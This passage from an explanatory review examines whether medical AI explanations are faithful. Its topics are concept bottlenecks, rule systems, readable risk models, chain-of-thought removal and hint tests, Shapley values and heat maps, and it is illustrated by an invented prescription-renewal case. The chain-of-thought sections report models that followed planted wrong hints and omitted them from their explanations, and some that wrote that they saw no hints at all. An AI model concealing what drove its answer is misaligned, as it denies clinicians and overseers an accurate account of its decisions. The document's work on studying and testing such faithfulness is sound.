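| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid) | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 |
| Clear lungs | 0.2 | 0.2 × −1.5 = −0.3 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Total | | 1.5 | −0.3 |

The model predicts pneumonia. If a radiologist decides that the apparent consolidation is a fold of skin and lowers its score to 0.1, the totals become −0.1 and 0.5, and the prediction changes to normal. *CBM-RAG* (Alam, Srivastav and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for making such corrections. It lists the concepts by contribution, lets the user edit their scores, and can highlight the part of the image behind each score. Five language-model agents then retrieve documents from the US National Institutes of Health and write the report.

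The classifier was right in 81% of cases on a collection of 33,920 X-rays, compared with 78% for the best of four other models. Accuracy fell sharply when Alam and colleagues removed the concepts with the largest contributions, and rose when they corrected three or four concepts in misclassified images. The contributions are therefore a faithful account of how the classifier gets from concepts to diagnosis, as expected from a model that adds them up.

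The weak point is the step from image to concept. A high "consolidation" score explains something only if it tracks what a radiologist would call consolidation, and the study doesn't compare the scores with radiologists' findings. Other systems have the same problem. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) observes that many recent models rely on software-generated or weakly labelled concepts. It points to XpertXAI, a system that uses lists of phrases defined by radiologists to extract concepts from radiology reports.

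The written report is even further removed from the classifier's arithmetic, because the agents that write it can add claims that weren't in the classifier's output. Alam and colleagues had five language models grade the reports. Average scores for reports written by several agents ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, slightly above those for a single agent. The reference for grading was also written by an AI model, so the scores measure agreement among models and could miss a mistake they all tend to make.

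### Rules that decide

A developer can also let fixed rules make the decision and use the language model only to fill in the form that the rules apply to. The rule-based system in the table above, which Hong's group had built earlier, stores clinical guidelines as machine-readable rules, and an inference engine applies them to the patient.

Rules are easy to test exhaustively when the form is short. Suppose Ruth's form has four yes-or-no fields: usual dose, recent refill, side effects and interacting drugs. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to fill it in, and a physician could read the outcome for each in a few minutes. Adding her last kidney test, with the values "normal", "reduced" and "unknown", makes 48. A rule that escalates whenever the test is unknown would have sent Ruth's request to a physician. A missing test is visible on the form because someone has to decide what an empty field means, whereas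 an agent in a conversation can fail to mention the test at all.

The rules explain faithfully how the form led to the decision, but they will justify the wrong action if the model filled in the form incorrectly. Showing Ruth the completed form before the decision would catch some of these errors. Marking where each value came from would also help a physician tell a laboratory result from a patient's recollection.

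Rule-based systems can handle only the cases their rules cover, and the rest have to go to a physician. They also show less about the alternatives. Hong and colleagues found that in many cases the rule-based system's reasoning formed part of the larger ArgMed-Agents graph, which also contained the arguments against the rejected options.

### Readable risk models as tools

Some medical decisions depend on a probability, such as the chance that a patient with pneumonia will die if she is sent home. An agent can get this number from a separate model that people can read. *AgentMD* (2024) has a library of 2,164 clinical risk calculators. It finds the ten calculators most relevant to a patient's notes, chooses among those that apply, and writes code to run them. If a value is missing, it calculates the risk for the best and worst cases and reports the range. For Ruth, a wide range would have shown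 that the missing kidney test mattered.

A generalised additive model is a readable model that can be more flexible than a simple points score. For a probability p and patient features x₁ to xₙ, it has the form:

logit(p) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + ... + fₙ(xₙ)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Each f is a curve, learned from data, that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk. The model only adds the curves together, so a doctor can look at them one at a time.

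*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to 14,199 patients with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. In its model, being under 50 lowers the total by about 0.25, and being 85 or older raises it by about 0.35. If b₀ is −2.1, which corresponds to a risk of 11%, and everything else adds up to zero, the younger patient's total is −2.35, a risk of about 9%, and the older patient's is −1.75, a risk of about 15%.

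The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives. Caruana and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The model scored 0.854 with curves alone and 0.858 with added terms for ten pairs of features, such as age and cancer. A random forest, a standard method that is much harder to read, scored 0.846. This supports Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least for data in tables.

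The curves also exposed a dangerous pattern: pneumonia patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. Researchers had first found this pattern in the 1990s while developing models to decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Their most accurate model was a neural network, but they found the pattern using another method, which learned readable rules. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used this pattern to choose who stayed at home could have denied those patients the intensive care they needed.

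The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what else it had learned, so they chose a simpler model for use with patients. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found the asthma effect again in their own model, this time as a single graphed term that an expert could delete or redraw.

Someone still has to notice the problem. The asthma error is easy to spot because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and Caruana and colleagues could only suspect the same cause. Another curve lowered the predicted risk for patients who had not had a blood urea nitrogen test, which can indicate kidney damage. The intensive-care model in Bern similarly rated patients without recent tests as safer.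 A renewal agent that used such a model would rate Ruth as safer because it had not received her kidney results.

When an agent uses a risk model as a tool, the model's curves explain only the risk score. The language model still chooses which risk model to use, takes the inputs from the clinical notes and describes the result. A physician would need to see these three steps as well as the curves.

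### What a prototype can establish

Prototypes like these show that a design is feasible and how accurate it is on a test set, but the test sets are often poor substitutes for practice. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that exam-style questions often leave out context that matters in a clinic. They built a benchmark from hospital data and found a pronounced gap between exam scores and accuracy on real clinical decisions, even for advanced models. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a higher MedQA score would not show this because MedQA uses exam questions.

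Accuracy also doesn't measure faithfulness. ArgMed-Agents could answer 83% of questions correctly even if its arguments reflected nothing inside the language model. Alam and colleagues tested their classifier's faithfulness by changing its concepts, but they did not test whether the text of the reports was faithful.

The tables in the Mayo Clinic review list improved transparency or trust for most of the nine systems, but Collaco and colleagues took these results from the developers' papers without verifying them. For CBM-RAG, the review lists fewer invented claims and better transparency, but Alam and colleagues state that they had not yet conducted formal usability studies in clinical settings. It is unknown whether any of these explanations improves patients' care. Finding out would take a study comparing care with and without them.

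### A framework for trustworthiness by design

Some researchers have tried to specify in advance what a trustworthy medical system needs. *A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) turns seven principles from a European Commission expert group into 85 requirements. For each requirement, it states who is responsible, who is affected, who monitors compliance, and whether developers must, should or could meet it.

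Only 16 of the 85 requirements are musts. The only must under transparency is telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Letting outsiders audit the system's documentation is a "should", and preferring transparent models is a "could". The framework recommends documenting a system's decisions, but none of the requirements explicitly includes storing a record of each one. A developer could meet every must and still leave an inspector unable to reconstruct Ruth's case.

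The requirements also differ in how testable they are. An inspector can quickly check whether users are told that they are dealing with AI, or whether the developer can restore the last stable version of the software. Other requirements name something measurable but set no minimum, as with the framework's list of measures for an explanation's faithfulness. A few would be very hard to test as worded, such as the requirement that developers "adequately" address the trade-off between performance and interpretability.

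Even the measurable criteria can be ambiguous. One of the framework's suggested measures of human oversight is how often clinicians intervene. A physician who overrides 1% of an agent's decisions may be supervising an excellent agent or approving the rest without reading them. To tell the difference, a tester would have to plant known errors and count how many the physician catches.

The framework is also inconsistent in places. Under human agency, it says a system "should" let patients withdraw their data from future training, but under robustness it says the system "must", so an auditor could not say whether a system without this option fails. The framework also requires a clinician to make the final decision, yet its description of treatment allows an automated decision to go directly to the patient, so Ruth's agent would fit that description while violating the requirement.

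The paper illustrates its principles with published research on heart disease and does not report a system built to meet them. The framework is most useful as a checklist of topics, which a developer would have to turn into tests. For a renewal agent, "handle missing data" could become "escalate every request without a recent kidney test". If the agent escalated all 300 of 300 randomly chosen requests of this kind, the developer could be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of similar requests. An agent with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

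## Tests of whether stated reasoning drives the answer

The stored trace of Ruth's renewal lists three reasons: a stable dose, no side effects and no interacting drugs. An inspector has to change these reasons and run the agent again to find out whether they drove the decision.

Perturbation tests check whether a model's stated reasoning drives its answer, and they have two main forms. In a removal test, researchers take away a reason that the model gave. If the reason mattered, the answer should change. In a cue test, they add something that should not affect the answer, such as a note that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the note caused the switch, and a faithful trace would mention it.

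A model's answers can vary from run to run, so a careful tester repeats each version. Suppose the inspector runs four versions of Ruth's request 20 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the request | Renewals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
| Ruth reports dizziness | 18 |
| Ruth reports ibuprofen | 1 |
| Ruth reports ibuprofen, and her account carries the note "pre-approved" | 15 |

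When the patient reports taking ibuprofen, renewals fall from 19 to 1, so the stated reason "no interacting drugs" affected the decision. Reporting dizziness barely changes the number of renewals, which suggests that "no side effects" had little influence. Adding the note raises renewals from 1 to 15 for a patient who takes ibuprofen. If none of those 15 traces mentions the note, they omit the main cause of the renewal.

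### Early tests on general questions

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an influential 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues gave models cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning trace short after each sentence and asked for an answer. On three sets of school science questions, the complete trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the answer was mostly fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. On algebra problems, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

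The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning traces. In one problem, the model had to find 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model continued from the mistake, calculated 6% and chose a wrong option. Replacing the whole trace with dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, so the benefit of reasoning did not come simply from having more text to process.

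In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before they answer, by planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in the trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them in its traces less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models writing that they saw no hints in a question, even though a hint had influenced the answer.

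### Removing facts from medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 medical exam questions from MedQA. Newer versions have since replaced these commercial models.

For the removal test, each model answered a question and listed up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked again. They calculated four measures:

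- **Causal density** is the share of a question's steps whose removal changes the answer, averaged over all questions.
- **Damage rate** is the share of removals that make the answer wrong, averaged over questions that the model first got right.
- **Rescue rate** is the share of removals that make the answer right, averaged over questions that the model first got wrong.
- **Causal net flip** is the damage rate minus the rescue rate.

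An invented example with four questions shows the arithmetic:

| Question | First answer | Steps | Removals that change the answer | Removals that make it wrong | Removals that make it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 4 | 2 | 2 | – |
| B | Right | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| C | Right | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| D | Wrong | 4 | 2 | – | 1 |

- causal density = (2/4 + 0 + 0 + 2/4) ÷ 4 = 0.25
- damage rate = (2/4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.17
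- rescue rate = 1/4 = 0.25
- causal net flip = 0.17 − 0.25 = −0.08

Afolabi and colleagues reported these results for the three models:

| Model | Accuracy before removals | Causal density | Damage rate | Rescue rate | Causal net flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.28 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.16 |

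Removing steps changed the answer about one time in ten. The net flips are all negative, and Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. They treat this as likely, though not definitive, evidence that the stated reasons did not drive the answers.

That conclusion about improvement does not follow from the figures. In the invented example, two removals did harm and only one helped, yet the net flip was negative because the damage rate averages over three questions and the rescue rate over one. The same thing happened in the study. An average removal would make about 5 of ChatGPT's 92 right answers wrong (92 × 0.05) and 2 or 3 of its 8 wrong answers right (8 × 0.31). The figures are about 9 and 2 for Claude, and 8 and 2 for Gemini. Accuracy fell for all three models because removals made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

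ChatGPT's rescue rate is also based on only eight questions. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's net flip is −0.54 to −0.02, and the intervals for Claude and Gemini include zero.

### Why a true reason can survive removal

A low causal density is harder to dismiss, but it does not show that 90% of the stated reasons were false. One of the study's examples describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. A model quoted "recurrent bacterial infections" as a reason, and the researchers redacted the phrase. The next sentence of the question still described several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the model could have relied on the infections both before and after the redaction.

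Even a perfect redaction can miss a reason when several reasons support the same decision. Suppose a one-page list of rules sends a renewal request to a physician if the patient reports dizziness or taking ibuprofen, and a patient reports both. Removing either fact leaves the decision unchanged, so the causal density is zero, even though both reasons are true and anyone can confirm them by reading the rules. Removing both facts would lead to a renewal. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, point out that removing single steps cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so redundancy could be common in MedQA.

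A changed answer can also be misleading. An uncertain model may give different answers to the same question. Afolabi and colleagues report no repeat runs of the unaltered questions, so part of the 10% may be random variation. The gap left by redaction could also affect the answer. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which redaction had little effect of its own, but they recommend testing neutral replacements.

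Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning to test whether the model uses what it writes. Afolabi and colleagues instead altered the question, which tests whether the model's answer depends on the fact it cites. The two results can differ because a model could use the silver hair to reach its diagnosis without using anything it wrote about the hair.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar removal test on six other models, most of them open-weight, using 150 MedQA questions. Each model named up to five clinical concepts behind its answer. Removing one of these concepts from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The answer changed 21% of the time when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong, which Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts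 and add plausible reasons afterwards.

Either redundancy or uncertainty could produce this pattern. An easy question may contain enough clues that a model can still answer it after one is removed, while a model that is unsure of a hard question may change its answer after almost any edit. Consistent with this, removals changed the answer more often on harder questions and less often when a model gave the same answer every time. To separate the two explanations, testers could rerun the unaltered question as often as the altered one. If the answer changed in 30% of altered runs and 20% of unaltered ones, the removal would account for about 10 percentage points.

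The study's worked example counts "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as reasons that drove an answer about a newborn with a heart defect. Both are conclusions, and the paper's summary of the baby's findings includes neither, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time on average but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. When two agents approve the same prescription, a physician should therefore check whether they give the same reasons. Different reasons could still both be valid, since a patient may have more than one good reason to take a drug.

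### Planting a wrong hint

The cue test by Afolabi and colleagues gave much clearer results. They added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
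| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Redundancy cannot explain these results, because the models answered about nine in ten questions correctly without the hint and most of their answers changed when the researchers added it. When the hint changes an answer, an explanation that cites only medical facts leaves out the reason for the change.

Claude followed the hint to the wrong option about as often when its explanation mentioned the hint (41 of 51 cases) as when it did not (39 of 49). Mentioning the hint would still help a physician, who could see that the answer depended on an unsupported claim and check it.

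There are two reasons for caution about the zeros. First, software searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed subtler acknowledgements. Second, the researchers examined only the two to four sentences of explanation that each model wrote for the reader, not a longer trace that the model may have produced beforehand.

That difference can be large. Young tested 12 reasoning models with openly available weights and searched their traces and final answers separately for words related to the hint. On average, about 87.5% of traces contained such words, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. ChatGPT's and Gemini's hidden traces may therefore have included the hints that were missing from their explanations. In Ruth's case, an inspector who had only the message on her screen could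 miss something in the stored trace.

The hint was also blunt. It appeared in the researchers' own instructions, which gave the model no reason to distrust it. A renewal agent would more often encounter a wrong statement in a referral letter or a patient's account. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent would follow such statements as readily, and Afolabi and colleagues leave that question to future tests of subtler and contradictory hints.

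A different cue had almost no effect. The researchers showed each model three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asked a question whose answer was not B. The models chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases, and their accuracy was slightly higher than without the pattern. Their explanations never mentioned the position of the options, but the pattern had little influence on their answers. This differs from what Turpin and colleagues found with older models. Newer models may resist this cue better, or MedQA questions may be easy enough that the models don't need it.

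### What doctors and lay people noticed

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the three models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum, scoring every reply from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

| Model | Medical accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Potential harm (physicians; lower is better) | Trustworthiness (lay people) | Ease of understanding (lay people) |
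|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 1.69 | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 2.03 | 3.91 | 4.03 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 3.49 | 2.98 | 2.04 | 3.83 | 4.20 |

The physicians' accuracy ratings differed by 0.54 points between the best and worst model, while the lay people's trust ratings differed by only 0.15. The ChatGPT replies that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. For Gemini, lay people placed more trust in the replies that physicians rated as more accurate.

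These ratings do not test faithfulness, because the raters saw only the replies. The lay group was also small, with an average age of about 25, so its ratings are weak evidence about patients like Ruth.

### Which cues go unmentioned

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of medical cues. The researchers took 1,804 multiple-choice questions and added seven types of hint, such as a user's suggestion, an appeal to clinical guidelines or a reference to the model's own earlier answer. Each type had two versions that favoured different options. With the unaltered questions, this gave about 27,000 inputs for each of seven models.

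The benchmark scores each model on accuracy without hints, resistance to hints, and whether its reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the answer. The reported acknowledgment scores make sense only as shares of the answers that switched, although the printed formula divides by all hinted questions. Under that formula, the best reported score, up to 84% for QwQ-32B, would require the model to follow hints at least 84% of the time, yet its resistance to hints was above average.

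GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 82.8% compared with 78.2% for QwQ-32B, but acknowledged hints only about 20% to 30% of the time. Ji and colleagues describe a trade-off between performance and safety, though seven models are too few to establish a general rule. They left o4-mini-high out of the faithfulness comparison because it often gave no explicit reasoning.

Acknowledgement rates varied greatly with the type of cue. When a hint referred to the model's earlier answer, the average acknowledgement score was below 10%, although such hints rarely changed answers. Young found a similar weakness in newer models. When a claim about a previous answer changed the result, the reasoning trace included an acknowledgement of it in 35.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when the result was changed by a hint that supposedly came from a stolen answer key.

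This matters for prescription renewals because every request comes with a history of earlier approvals. If an agent renews Ruth's tablets mainly because someone renewed them in September, it may still write in its trace that it checked her side effects and other drugs. A tester could look for this by giving the agent pairs of requests that differ only in whether an earlier renewal appears.

The scores also depend on which system marks them. Young had two systems judge the same 10,276 cases in which a hint changed an answer. One found acknowledgement in 69.7% of them and the other in 82.6%. For individual models, the stricter system's results ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It scored DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%, far above the 39% in Anthropic's study. Young attributes part of the gap to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A developer's claim that its model is "75% faithful"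 therefore means little unless the developer also describes the hints and the marking rules.

Removal tests and cue tests can also rank the same model differently. MiniMax-M2.5 acknowledged 73.1% of influential hints in Young's study. In Bolla's study, removing a concept the model had cited changed its answer only 13% of the time, the lowest share of the six models.

### When the trace includes tool calls

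The medical tests described so far used exam questions, and the models had nothing to look up. An agent's record also contains actions, in the form of tool calls. If Ruth's trace reads "checked fill history", an auditor can check this against the pharmacy's log without running an experiment.

A tool's reply is also easier to perturb than a phrase in an exam question. The tester can replace "last fill 87 days ago" with "last fill 400 days ago" and change nothing else. Bolla and colleagues warn that removing a medical term from a question may not remove what the model learned about it in training. A model is very unlikely to have learned Ruth's fill history in training, so it has to get the date from the database.

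However, a tool call shows only that the agent asked for the information, not that it used the reply. Some actions show that it did. If the tester changes the dose in the database from 20 to 10 milligrams and the agent orders 10, the reply determined the dose. The decision to renew doesn't include a value from the reply, so the tester has to look for changes in that decision over many runs.

An agent's freedom to choose its next step complicates the test. Suppose the 400-day gap leads the agent to ask Ruth why she stopped taking her tablets, and her answer leads it to escalate. If the tester changes the date and lets the agent continue freely, the result shows the date's total effect, including any that comes from the agent asking different questions. Replaying the original conversation with only the date changed leaves out that part. An inspector would need both tests to explain the decision.

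Dividing a task into steps may also make a model rely more on what it has written. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting a model's written reasoning changed its answer much more often when the model had first split the question into smaller ones. This is encouraging for agents that work in stages, but the study did not test medical agents. Jiang and colleagues found no clinical test of this kind that used free-text answers or long patient records.

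### The case for incomplete traces

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting a hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful. A short text cannot report everything that influenced a large neural network, so a trace may give only some of the real reasons without being false.

Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. The hint can act directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. They measured the probability of the hinted answer while changing either the question or the trace:

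direct effect = P(question with hint, original trace) − P(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = P(original question, trace written with hint) − P(original question, original trace)

Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 10% with the original question and trace. It rises to 30% when the tester adds the hint but keeps the original trace, and to 35% when the tester keeps the original question but swaps in the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint. The direct effect of the hint is 20 percentage points, and its indirect effect through the trace is 25.

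In the main tests on three small models, the indirect effect of a professor's supposed opinion (its effect on the answer through the reasoning trace) was above zero on every set of questions, even when the trace did not mention the professor. The traces therefore helped determine the answers and were not just explanations that the model added afterwards. Several tests on larger models showed similar effects.

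This is good evidence that the reasoning text affects the answer, but it may not reassure a physician. A hint can distort the medical argument in a trace without being mentioned there. The physician would then read an argument that helped produce the answer but still not know why the model argued that way. The omission can also matter legally, as it would under the US credit rules on principal reasons.

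Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint is more likely to appear at least once when a model writes many traces. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single traces are incomplete. But a model that usually omits the hint could produce the same figure. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). An inspector investigating Ruth's renewal has only the one trace that the agent wrote at the time.

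An incomplete trace can still be useful evidence. Suppose an improper cue drives 100 of an agent's 1,000 decisions. The traces mention the cue in 70 of those cases and, for unrelated reasons, in 18 of the other 900. The cue therefore drove 70 of the 88 decisions whose traces mention it (80%) and 30 of the 912 whose traces do not (about 3%). If traces mentioned the cue in only 25 of the 100 cases, it would have driven about 8% of the decisions whose traces do not mention it, hardly better than the 10% an inspector would expect without reading any traces. How much reassurance an inspector can take from a trace that omits the cue therefore depends on how often traces mention the cue when it drives the decision, and someone has to measure that rate for the particular agent and cue.

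Lanham and colleagues suggest that models rely more on written reasoning when they have limited ability to answer without it, so traces should be most informative on tasks the model cannot do without writing out the steps. In their tests, reasoning raised accuracy on algebra problems from 28% to 43%, and shortening the trace changed the answers to these problems the most. On the easiest science questions, accuracy was 96% with or without reasoning, and the trace hardly affected the answer.

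For a medical agent, the trace of a long dose calculation may therefore deserve more weight than the trace of a routine renewal. Ruth's case takes little reasoning, so the model could have settled on renewal before writing "Criteria met". Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. As models improve, they may no longer need to write out a dose calculation, and its trace may then deserve less weight too.

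Developers can try to make models depend more on their reasoning traces. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as faithful if the instruction affects the answer only through the trace. Its method, which combines training with restrictions during use, improved measured faithfulness by an average of 37% over the strongest alternatives, while accuracy remained competitive. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of text alone are not enough, and that researchers also need to intervene on the concepts inside the model.

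## Tests of feature scores, heat maps and inspection of a model's internals

Researchers can also explain a decision without using anything the model writes. Some methods calculate how much each input contributed to the output, and others examine the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. These explanations can be unfaithful too, so they need tests of their own.

### Shapley values

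A Shapley value measures how far one feature, such as age or blood glucose, moved a model's prediction for one person. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it into a method called SHAP, which is now one of the most common ways to explain predictions from tables of data. With n features, the score of feature i is:

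φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only those features are known. The sum covers every possible S. The result is the average change in the expected prediction when feature i is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

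Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with two features. A model predicts diabetes from a blood glucose reading and from the carbohydrates in the breakfast that the patient ate before the test, against her doctor's instructions. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes. Having it adds 40 to the reading, and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4. For a patient with a reading of 135 who ate 90 grams, their equations give these probabilities:

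| Known features | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Glucose only | 37% |
| Breakfast only | 15% |
| Both | 2% |

Two features can appear in two orders, so each score is an average of two changes:

- glucose: ½ × (37 − 15) + ½ × (2 − 15) = +4.5 percentage points
- breakfast: ½ × (15 − 15) + ½ × (2 − 37) = −17.5 percentage points

The scores add up to −13 percentage points, the difference between this patient's 2% and the average patient's 15%. Shapley values always add up this way. For a patient in the clinical guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), they sum to −0.19, so her predicted risk is 19 percentage points below the average.

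A big breakfast lowers the prediction because it accounts for the high reading, which would otherwise point to diabetes. The −17.5 describes how the model uses that information and does not show that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a modified score that gives breakfast no importance, but someone must first supply a diagram of what causes what, and in much of medicine that is not settled.

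The scores also depend on the background data used to fill in unknown features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of background data. Suppose a model adds half a percentage point of risk for each year of age. Ruth, who is 67, gets +10 points for her age if the background is adults with an average age of 47, and +1 point if it is lisinopril patients with an average age of 65. Both scores are correct, because each compares her with a different group. Lenders face the same choice of comparison group when they look for the "principal reasons" for a refusal.

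Models trained on nearly the same data can give features very different scores. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) used data from the Framingham heart study to compare the models in an ensemble, a group whose predictions are averaged. Two measures of blood pressure were the most important features in one model and ranked at the bottom in some others.

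Even for a single model, a small change in the patient can change the scores if the model is complex, and the reader can't tell this from the scores. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want providers to attach a card that states how far each explanation holds. Their example card for a loan states that a refused applicant would qualify with savings of 100 Deutschmarks, but only while she has no checking account. An auditor could reasonably ask for the same with medical scores, since the provider can best measure their stability.

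Shapley values work best when an agent applies a model to a short form. Ruth's form has four yes-or-no fields, so an exact calculation needs only 16 combinations. A thousand-word conversation has no obvious list of features, and deleting words from it causes the same problems that removal tests have with exam questions.

### Heat maps on medical images

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. The simplest kind, a gradient map, shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM does a similar calculation at a late layer of the network and highlights broader regions. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) lists such maps among the main ways developers have tried to make radiology models trustworthy.

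In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output end, and drew the maps again. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a faithful map should change completely. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but some other popular methods mostly traced the edges of objects and produced nearly the same picture as before. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still be misleading.

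In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best at locating disease, but all seven did worse than a radiologist, and the gaps were largest for small or irregularly shaped findings.

Agreement with radiologists tests plausibility more than faithfulness. If a model recognised pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the image, a faithful map would highlight the label and score badly. A poor match can therefore result from an unfaithful map or from a model that relies on the wrong features. A good match is also ambiguous, because a method that always highlighted the lungs would score fairly well for lung disease.

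*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. It measured how much of a model's attention, its internal weighting of image regions, fell inside boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease. Across 200 images, the share was 14.2% when the model gave the same answer to a reworded question and 8.4% when it changed its answer. Even when the answers were consistent, about 86% of the attention fell outside the boxes, though attention is as imperfect a guide here as it is for text.

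They also replaced the X-rays with blank grey images. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, gave the same answer as before 85% of the time, and the smaller MedGemma-4B did so 66% of the time. A heat map over the original X-ray could look convincing in all of these cases, even if the model had answered from the question alone. But a model that does use the X-rays can also have a high percentage. If 80% of the correct answers are "no", a model that reads every X-ray perfectly and answers "no" to every blank image would give the same answer 80% of the time. An auditor should therefore count how often the model still reports a disease when the image is blank.

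### How researchers find concepts inside a language model

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, uses 3,584 numbers per token at each of its 28 layers. Researchers treat the list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to concepts.

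One way to find a concept's direction is to subtract averages. Suppose a model represented each note with only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for notes about kidney disease and (1, 2) for other notes. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction for kidney disease lies along the first number. A new note at (4, 7) would score high for kidney disease, and one at (1, 9) would score low. A probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction like this from labelled examples.

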